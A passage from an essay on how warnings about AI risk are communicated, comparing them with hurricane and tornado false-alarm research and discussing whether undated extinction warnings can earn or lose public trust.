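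Restrained language can meet Davis's standard. If Russell came to worry about superintelligence by thinking about ordinary machines with badly chosen goals, as Alexander thought possible, a calm book about such machines gives readers his real reasons. Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues are harder to defend by this standard because they held back some of their reasons in their paper for academics.

#### False alarms in weather warnings

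Disaster researchers have tried to measure whether false alarms make warnings less credible. In 1998 Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter published a study of coastal residents in the Carolinas who had faced evacuation orders for two hurricanes in the summer of 1996. The first hurricane largely spared many of them, but this had little influence on whether they left for the second.

In a 2009 study of American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found a much larger effect. Where the share of past warnings that were false was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more. They inferred that people who had sat through too many false alarms were slower to take shelter. This is a correlation between places, but it counts against Alexander's view that being wrong does no harm.

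Tornado warnings are only loosely comparable to warnings about AI. A tornado warning comes from one official source and covers a small area for a short time. People there know by evening whether it was right, and if it was a false alarm, they have spent an hour in the basement needlessly. Warnings that AI may one day escape human control come from many people who disagree with each other, and there is no set date by which they can be judged. Most listeners also do nothing in response that they could later regret, so they have less chance to learn that a warning was false and less reason to resent it.

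Americans show no sign of such fatigue so far. Pew found general concern about AI slightly higher in the summer after the disappointment over GPT-5. This is weak evidence, because a question about general concern would not show whether people who worry about their jobs have stopped listening to anyone who talks about extinction.

Warnings of extinction also can't be confirmed afterward, because nobody would be left to do so. People can only ever see such warnings proved false or not yet due. Speakers who give no date avoid being proved wrong when it passes, but they leave the public with nothing to check. Forecasters who give dates for earlier and smaller events, such as AI outperforming the best programmers, risk being proved wrong within a few years, but they can also earn some trust before the larger prediction matters.
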